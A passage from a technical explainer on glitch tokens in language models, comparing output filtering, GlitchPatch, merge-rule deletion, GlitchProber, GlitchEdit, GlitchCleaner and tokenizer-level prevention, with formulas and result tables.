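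Other programs already filter tool results, so they are a convenient place to add a glitch token check. ai-tool-guard's *Output Filtering* describes filters that run after a tool finishes and before the model reads the result. Each filter in turn can pass, change or block the result. They mainly remove passwords and personal data. llm ffw scans tool requests and results using fixed text rules. Its rules for personal data are off by default to avoid silently changing legitimate data, and the same default would be sensible for glitch token rules. Neither program's documentation of these filters mentions glitch tokens.

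The glitch probe in garak only tests a model and doesn't filter its output.

A proper test of an output filter would use conversations in which a model writes strings on the filter's list and has to use them again later. Researchers could run each conversation with and without the filter and compare how often the later answers are correct. They would also have to run ordinary conversations to see how often the filter makes a good answer worse.

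### What the filter misses

A filter lets through any glitch token that isn't on its list, and a list from GlitchHunter or GlitchProber would probably leave out more than a third of glitch tokens. A list that contains only decodable text also leaves out incomplete tokens. Unreachable tokens don't need to be on the list.

If a provider keeps its tokenizer closed, the developer has to rely on string search, which is less exact. The provider could run an exact scan on its own servers, but customers couldn't check it.

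**New checkpoints.** A filter needs a new list whenever the weights change, including when a developer trains an existing model further. Tang and colleagues say their table needs rebuilding after any such change. A list made for a different model can miss many glitch tokens. For example, the list for Llama-3.1-70B would miss at least 28% of those in Llama-3.1-8B. The provider of a closed model may change the weights without telling anyone, and the filter will then keep using the old list.

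A filter that scans only the model's output misses glitch tokens that enter the context from anywhere else. For the programming assistant in the previous section, it would leave about 98% of the text unchecked. The algorithm above avoids this by scanning the whole input.

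## Can a glitch token be repaired or prevented instead of removed?

Developers can repair most glitch tokens without changing the text if they control which token IDs reach the model. In an October 2026 preprint, Tang and colleagues describe GlitchPatch, which replaces a glitch token with normal tokens that spell the same string. It fixed an average of 85.10% of the glitch tokens in ten open models. Three methods that change the model itself fixed fewer tokens in the same tests. Developers mostly have to prevent glitch tokens before training, while they can still choose the vocabulary and the data.

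### Why deleting merge rules fails

The simplest repair is to delete the merge rule that creates the glitch token. In the first section's toy vocabulary, deleting the rule "zed + fan" would leave the username as "zed" and "fan", which the model may know well. But deleting a rule also breaks up any longer normal token built from the glitch token. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, deleting the rule that creates "rastructure" would also break up "Infrastructure".

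Tang and colleagues measured the damage in two models. They deleted the rules for all glitch tokens at once, then again asked each model to repeat every vocabulary entry, spell it and count its characters. The token counts in the table are calculated from their percentages.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens fixed | 36.82% (about 8,110) | 40.73% (about 12,000) |
| Normal tokens broken | 9.73% (about 10,340) | 6.48% (about 14,180) |
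| Glitch tokens in the vocabulary, before and after | 17.17%, 18.91% | 11.86%, 12.74% |

Both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before. Normal tokens outnumber glitch tokens by about five to one in Llama and seven to one in Qwen, so the small share of normal tokens that broke outnumbered the much larger share of glitch tokens that were repaired.

Splitting the tokens further did not solve the problem. When the researchers also deleted the rules for a glitch token's two parts, the fix rate fell to 33.14% in Llama but rose to 44.23% in Qwen. Deleting rules one level deeper raised it to 37.84% in Llama and lowered it to 38.61% in Qwen. The damage to normal tokens grew at each level in both models.

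### How GlitchPatch chooses a replacement

GlitchPatch leaves the merge rules unchanged. It searches in advance for the best replacement for each glitch token and saves the results in a table.

To find possible replacements, the program treats the gaps between a string's bytes, including its start and end, as points. It links two points whenever a normal token matches the bytes between them, and any route from the start to the end is a possible replacement. "zedfan" has nine such routes in the toy vocabulary. If "zed" is also a glitch token, only six remain, because every token in a replacement must be normal.

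A glitch token can be split into pieces other than the ones byte-pair encoding used to build it. For example, "rastructure" could become "ra" and "structure" if the vocabulary contains both and the model handles them correctly. When the researchers allowed only the original pieces, the fix rate for Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.50% to 73.82%.

**Ranking them.** A long string can have too many routes to test, so GlitchPatch first gives each route p a rough score:

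J(p) = Σ f(vⱼ) + 0.5 Σ f(vⱼ₋₁, vⱼ) + 0.02 Δ(p)

Here f(vⱼ) is the share of three short test prompts that the model fails for piece vⱼ, and f(vⱼ₋₁, vⱼ) is the same share for two neighbouring pieces together. Δ(p) is the number of extra tokens. Lower scores are better. If the model handles two pieces reliably on their own but fails one of the three prompts for the pair, the score is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.02, or about 0.19. GlitchPatch sends the eight best routes to a fuller test and excludes any that add more than eight tokens.

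**Testing them.** A candidate must first pass three check prompts, one each for repeating, spelling and counting. GlitchPatch then tries it on twelve more prompts and calculates its utility for glitch token g:

U(g, p) = N_fix / m − κ N_reg / m₊ − λ Δ(p) / B

- **Repair gain, N_fix / m.** N_fix is the number of prompts that the model failed with the glitch token but passes with the replacement. The total number of prompts, m, is 12.
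- **Regression penalty, κ N_reg / m₊.** m₊ is the number of prompts that the model passed with the glitch token, and N_reg is how many of those it now fails. The weight κ is 2, so that breaking something costs more than fixing something gains.
- **Length cost, λ Δ(p) / B.** B is the limit of eight extra tokens and λ is 0.02, so this term only separates candidates that are otherwise almost equal.

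Suppose the model passes four of the twelve prompts with the original glitch token, and GlitchPatch compares two replacements:

| | Fixed | Broken | Extra tokens | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement A | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.583 − 0.5 − 0.0025 = 0.081 |
| Replacement B | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 − 0 − 0.0075 = 0.493 |

GlitchPatch chooses B because breaking one prompt lowers A's utility by as much as fixing six prompts raises it. It keeps the glitch token unless a replacement has a utility above 0.05.

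**Confirming the replacement.** The chosen replacement must pass four final prompts not used in the earlier steps. If it fails one, GlitchPatch keeps the glitch token instead of trying the runner-up, because trying one candidate after another would eventually let a bad one through by luck. Each set of prompts is worded differently, and none matches the prompts used to measure the reported fix rates. The high rates are therefore unlikely to come from fitting the replacements to particular questions, although nearly all the prompts test the same three skills.

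The tokenizer encodes each request as usual. GlitchPatch then looks up each ID once in the table and swaps in any saved replacement, so token 12 in the toy vocabulary ("zedfan") might become tokens 11 and 9 ("zed" and "fan"). It doesn't run the tokenizer again, so nothing rejoins the pieces. The new IDs decode to the same bytes, and "Infrastructure" stays a single token even though GlitchPatch splits "rastructure" when it appears as its own token.

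The swap makes the input slightly longer, which raised total response time by only 0.33–0.71% in requests with a replaced token on the three models examined in detail.

### What it fixes

The next table shows the share of each vocabulary that failed at least one of the three basic tests before and after GlitchPatch, then the fix rates of all four methods. Tang and colleagues ran the other three methods themselves on the same tokens.

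| Model | Glitch rate before | After | GlitchPatch | GlitchCleaner | GlitchEdit | GlitchProber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.17% | 2.58% | 85.00% | 68.07% | 59.16% | 21.29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.38% | 1.11% | 91.04% | 78.48% | 65.03% | 30.97% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.75% | 1.51% | 89.00% | 81.28% | 66.37% | 36.19% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 18.42% | 3.59% | 80.50% | 59.12% | 51.77% | 12.35% |
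| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.86% | 1.48% | 87.50% | 74.02% | 60.48% | 27.01% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 12.50% | 1.81% | 85.52% | 76.06% | 61.67% | 30.09% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 14.20% | 2.34% | 83.49% | 64.62% | 52.82% | 17.57% |
| Mistral-7B | 19.50% | 3.62% | 81.46% | 67.45% | 53.04% | 20.96% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 13.20% | 2.25% | 82.97% | 77.59% | 62.83% | 35.69% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 15.80% | 2.44% | 84.53% | 60.59% | 50.77% | 14.22% |
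| Mean | 14.88% | 2.27% | 85.10% | 70.73% | 58.39% | 24.63% |

Much of this comes from choosing the pieces carefully. On three of the models, replacing each glitch token with its two original parts fixed only 38–44% of them. Splitting each token into single characters or bytes fixed 48–54%, even with no limit on length.

The repair also helped in the practical tasks described in the second section:

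| Task | No repair | GlitchCleaner | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity questions | 43.7% | 58.4% | 69.3% |
| Verbatim copying | 39.5% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
| Code identifiers | 52.6% | 61.3% | 68.3% |
| Mean accuracy | 45.2% | 57.9% | 67.8% |

Even after the repair, the models got about a third of the answers wrong, though not necessarily because of glitch tokens.

In the test with harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 23.4% to 6.1%. With GlitchEdit the rate was 8.8%, although it fixed far fewer tokens. Moving a token's embedding back into the model's usual range might therefore be enough to restore a refusal, even if the model doesn't learn to read the token correctly.

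### Weak points in the GlitchPatch results

Tang and colleagues report that GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens in any model. This would be true even if every replacement were bad, because normal tokens aren't in the table and keep their IDs. The result also doesn't show whether the model got worse at tasks it could already do with a glitch token. Many tokens on these broad lists fail only the counting test, and splitting such a token could make the model worse at understanding it. The regression penalty guards against this, but only for tasks like those in the twelve prompts.

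The other methods also did little damage to normal tokens. GlitchCleaner broke the most, 713 out of about 1.58 million across the ten models, or about one in 2,200. GlitchPatch's higher fix rate seems a better reason to prefer it than the fact that it broke none.

The researchers explain what happened to the 3,681 glitch tokens that GlitchPatch did not fix in Qwen3.8-27B:

| Reason | Share of all glitch tokens |
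|---|---|
| No other sequence of normal tokens within the limits | 5.0% |
| No replacement with a high enough utility | 5.6% |
| Saved replacement failed the final evaluation | 1.7% |
| Model failed all twelve prompts with the original token | 0.1% |
| Replacement failed the confirmation prompts | 0.1% |

Single bytes and other very short tokens have no alternative spelling, so no table can repair them. For other tokens, the repair rate rose with the number of alternative spellings, from 85.4% for those with one to three to 98.7% for those with more than fifty.

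The formula works badly for the worst glitch tokens. If the model fails all twelve prompts, m₊ is zero, the penalty is undefined, and GlitchPatch leaves the token alone. If the model passes just one prompt, perhaps by guessing whether a length lies in a given range, a replacement that fixes the other eleven but fails that one has a utility of 11/12 − 2, which is below −1. GlitchPatch then rejects the replacement, even though it is plainly better. This seems easy to correct, for example by capping the penalty.

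The full test also seems to reject many replacements that would have worked. When the researchers skipped it and relied on the rough ranking alone, the fix rate for Qwen3.8-27B fell only from 87.50% to 85.34%. When they kept the test but gave it just the top-ranked candidate, the rate fell to 71.83%. GlitchPatch makes up for these rejections by trying eight candidates.

GlitchPatch can fix a token only if its table has a replacement for it. It fixed 91.04% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-70B, so its table must have replacements for at least that share. In the practical tasks, however, it replaced at most 89.9% of the sampled tokens in any of the five models, including Llama-3.1-70B. Chance could explain part of the gap. Some strings may also have merged with the text around them, so that the tokenizer never produced the listed ID.

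Nobody has independently confirmed these results. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the method's developers plan to release the code and data only when it is published. They also had to configure the three competing methods themselves, one of which, GlitchEdit, is their own earlier work.

The table is valid for only one checkpoint, and rebuilding it took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 graphics processors, a small expense for a company that runs its own models. The build starts from a finished list of glitch tokens, so testing the vocabulary to find them probably adds to that time. A provider could also run GlitchPatch, without changing the model, for customers who can send only text to its API.

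### Repairs inside the model

The most direct repair is to train the model on the tokens it missed. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7b-chat with 3,000 examples of correctly repeated tokens. After this training, the model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, about the same as random guessing.

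*GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) reports much milder damage from retraining five models in a similar way. The average MMLU score fell from 50.77% to 49.03%, and the average on school mathematics problems fell from 31.43% to 25.46%. The harm evidently depends on how the models are trained. Still, teaching a model to repeat strings can weaken more important skills, so the three methods below change the model as little as possible.

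**GlitchProber** corrects a model's internal values while the model runs. Zhang and colleagues first recorded the MLP values, called neurons, for a random 10% of the normal tokens. They looked for neurons that were above 1 for more than 99% of these tokens, and for neurons that never rose above 1. When the model reads a glitch token, GlitchProber adds β to the neurons that should be active and divides those that should be inactive by α. It estimates β and α from the average differences between normal and glitch tokens.

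The program does this only in the layers it also uses for detection, because changes closer to the output made the repair less effective. On five older models it repaired an average of 50.06% of the glitch tokens. A cruder version with the same fixed β and α for every model repaired 36.79%. The estimates therefore help, but adjusting the right neurons repairs many tokens even without them.

**GlitchEdit** permanently changes the token's row in the embedding table. Tang and colleagues introduced it in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. It mixes the row with those of nearby normal tokens. In the comparison with GlitchPatch, it tried between one and ten neighbours and mixing weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and kept a change only if the model's behaviour improved. A simple version of the mixture would be

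x_new = (1 − α) x_old + α x̄

where x̄ is the average of the neighbours' rows. This needs no training and doesn't slow the model down. But a mixture of other tokens' rows has no obvious way to encode the exact spelling of a rare username, which may be why the fix rate is moderate. In models with tied embeddings, the edit also changes how likely the model is to write the token.

**GlitchCleaner** adds a small trained module that switches on when the input contains a listed glitch token. It uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, A and B:

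W′ = W + λ (α / r) A B

The switch λ is 1 if the input contains a glitch token and 0 otherwise. Fan and colleagues set both the scaling factor α and the rank r to 4. For a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 numbers, A and B together have 4 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 60,416 numbers, while the full matrix has about 45 million. They trained these modules in the later layers so that the model would answer correctly about glitch tokens, and repaired an average of 86.88% of the glitch tokens in five older models.

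They describe the repair as lossless because the model is unchanged when no glitch token is present. But the switch applies to the whole input, so one glitch token early in a long conversation keeps the module on for every later turn whose context still includes it, and this affects how the model processes the rest of the text. The harm seems small, since GlitchCleaner lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points in Tang and colleagues' test of questions about the normal words around a glitch token.

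### Why the results differ from the reruns

GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner both did worse when the GlitchPatch researchers ran them:

| Method | Result in its own paper | Result in the GlitchPatch paper |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 50.06% of glitch tokens fixed | 24.63% fixed |
| GlitchCleaner | 86.88% fixed | 70.73% fixed |
| GlitchEdit | Unsafe answers down from 96.36% to 2.87% | 58.39% fixed; unsafe answers down from 23.4% to 8.8% |

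The rerun's stricter definition of success may not be the reason for its lower rates. The two original papers based their rates on repetition alone, whereas a repaired token in the rerun had to pass repetition, spelling and counting. But when Tang and colleagues scored only the tokens that had failed repetition, GlitchProber's rate was still just 22.9% and GlitchCleaner's 68.3%. This doesn't entirely rule out the stricter definition as the explanation, because those tokens may still have had to pass all three tests to count as repaired.

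For GlitchCleaner, a more likely reason is that Fan and colleagues trained the module on the glitch tokens and prompts they later used to test it, so it could partly memorise the answers. The rerun used other prompts, and on Llama-3.1-8B, which both papers include, the fix rate fell from 95.09% to 68.07%. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how the module would perform in an application.

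GlitchProber's constants need adjusting for each model, and someone who knows the method well may do this better. The original paper and the rerun also used different models. The closest match is Mistral-7B, where the original paper reports 37.60% for version 0.1 and the rerun 20.96% for version 0.2. Fan and colleagues give 50.08% for GlitchProber, but they took its repair rates from the original paper instead of measuring them again, so their figure does not resolve the discrepancy.

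Estimates of speed vary even more. Fan and colleagues found that a simple version of GlitchProber cut Llama 2's output from 66.30 to 11.82 tokens per second, while the GlitchPatch researchers measured a delay of only about 9%, presumably because Fan's version was much less efficient. GlitchCleaner slowed the model by about 5% in its own paper and 1% in the rerun.

Side effects on general ability also differ by model. In Zhang and colleagues' own test, GlitchProber reduced Llama 2's MMLU score from 45.3% to 41.7%. Fan and colleagues saw almost no change in Llama 2, but Yi-6B-Chat's score on mathematics problems fell from 40.71% to 11.22%. Anyone who changes a model's internals needs to rerun the full set of regression tests, even if the average effect looks harmless.

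### Preventing glitch tokens

Prevention is cheapest before training, because a vocabulary is easy to change until a model has learned to use it.

**Building the tokenizer on the training data** is the option with the best evidence. Land and Bartolo found far fewer under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX 20B than in OLMo v1.7, which uses the same tokenizer but different training data. A developer can also encode the training data before training starts, count how often each token occurs, and either remove the rare ones or add text that contains them. The counting adds little work, since the developer has to encode the data anyway. The main drawback is that the developer can't use a ready-made tokenizer and has to build another whenever the data change substantially.

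More training can help too. Fan and colleagues counted 2,539 glitch tokens in version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1,020 in version 0.3. They attribute the drop to larger and broader training data, but they did not test this explanation separately.

Training the tokenizer and the model on matching data can't prevent leftover fragments such as " practition", because byte-pair encoding creates them while building tokens for longer words. A tokenizer could keep the merge rule that forms a fragment but split the fragment again if it remains after all merges. In the toy vocabulary, "zedfan" would remain one token, while "zed" alone would become "z" and "ed". This avoids the damage from deleting merge rules. A few rare strings would take more tokens, and complete usernames would stay in the vocabulary because they are not leftovers.

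A developer can also prune the vocabulary by deleting entries such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". This is fairly safe if the tokenizer doesn't build any longer tokens from the entry, as is the case for "zedfan". In the merge-rule experiment, which ignored that condition in a finished model, deletion broke 6–10% of normal tokens. The remaining tokens must also keep their IDs, or the model will look up the wrong embedding rows. Neither problem arises if the developer deletes the entries before training, and the freed places can then go to more useful strings.

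**BPE-dropout** makes the tokenizer randomly skip some merges during training, so the model sees the same word split in different ways. If the tokenizer skips one merge in ten, it will split "zedfan" into "zed" and "fan" roughly one time in ten. The toy corpus contains the username ten times, so "zed" would occur about twice instead of once. Leftover tokens in a real vocabulary would get more training in the same way.

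BPE-dropout, which randomly varies how words are split during training, would give the model more practice with unusual splits. That could make a later repair like GlitchPatch more effective. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which BPE-dropout made models more robust to such splits. It can't help with a username that is missing from the training data, since there is nothing to split. Training also takes more compute, because split words take up more tokens. No one seems to have published a test of how many glitch tokens BPE-dropout prevents.

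A model that reads single bytes needs only 256 vocabulary entries for text, so no username or text fragment gets its own entry. The model might still have learned nothing about SolidGoldMagikarp, but its input would include every letter of the name, so it would have a much better chance of copying it.

Using bytes instead of tokens makes the input longer. If a typical token covers four bytes, a 1,000-token document becomes a sequence of 4,000 bytes. Standard attention compares each position with all earlier ones, so it would need about 16 times as many comparisons. Grouping bytes inside the model can reduce this number but makes the model more complicated. Splitting glitch tokens into bytes has worked poorly in existing models, but this is little evidence of how well a model trained on bytes would work, because the existing models were trained on longer tokens.

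### Comparing the methods

For a finished model on a server that accepts token IDs, GlitchPatch looks like the best repair so far, if others can reproduce its results. It keeps the text intact and is easy to switch off. For a new model, the first step should be to match the vocabulary to the training data and count the tokens before training. In the table, "own" marks a result from the method's original paper, and "rerun" marks one from the GlitchPatch paper.

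| Method | Access needed | What changes | Fix rate | Side effects | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filtering | Text and a glitch token list; the tokenizer for exact matches | The text, or the IDs if the filter splits tokens | No published test | False alarms; edits can damage names, code and links | New list for each checkpoint |
| GlitchPatch | Server that accepts token IDs | IDs of glitch tokens | 85.10% (own) | None for normal tokens; slightly longer input | New table for each checkpoint |
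| Merge-rule deletion | Tokenizer | How the tokenizer splits all text | 37–41% on two models | Breaks 6–10% of normal tokens | New rules for each checkpoint |
| GlitchEdit | Model weights | Embeddings of glitch tokens | 58.39% (rerun) | Breaks about 0.01% of normal tokens | New edits for each checkpoint |
| GlitchCleaner | Weights and the software that runs the model | Small added module | 86.88% (own), 70.73% (rerun) | Breaks about 0.05% of normal tokens; 1–5% slower | New training for each checkpoint |
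| GlitchProber | Internal values while the model runs | MLP values | 50.06% (own), 24.63% (rerun) | Lower test scores in some models; at least 9% slower | New measurements for each checkpoint |
| Tokenizer built on the training data | Control before training | Vocabulary | Prevents most severe cases in one comparison | No ready-made tokenizer | New tokenizer when the data change |
| Removing leftovers or pruning | Tokenizer, ideally before training | Vocabulary | Not measured as prevention | Some rare strings take more tokens | New check for each vocabulary |
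| Varied segmentations | Control of training | How the training text is split | Not measured | Longer training sequences | None after training |
| Reading bytes | New model design | Input units | No multi-byte tokens to fix | Input about four times as long | None |
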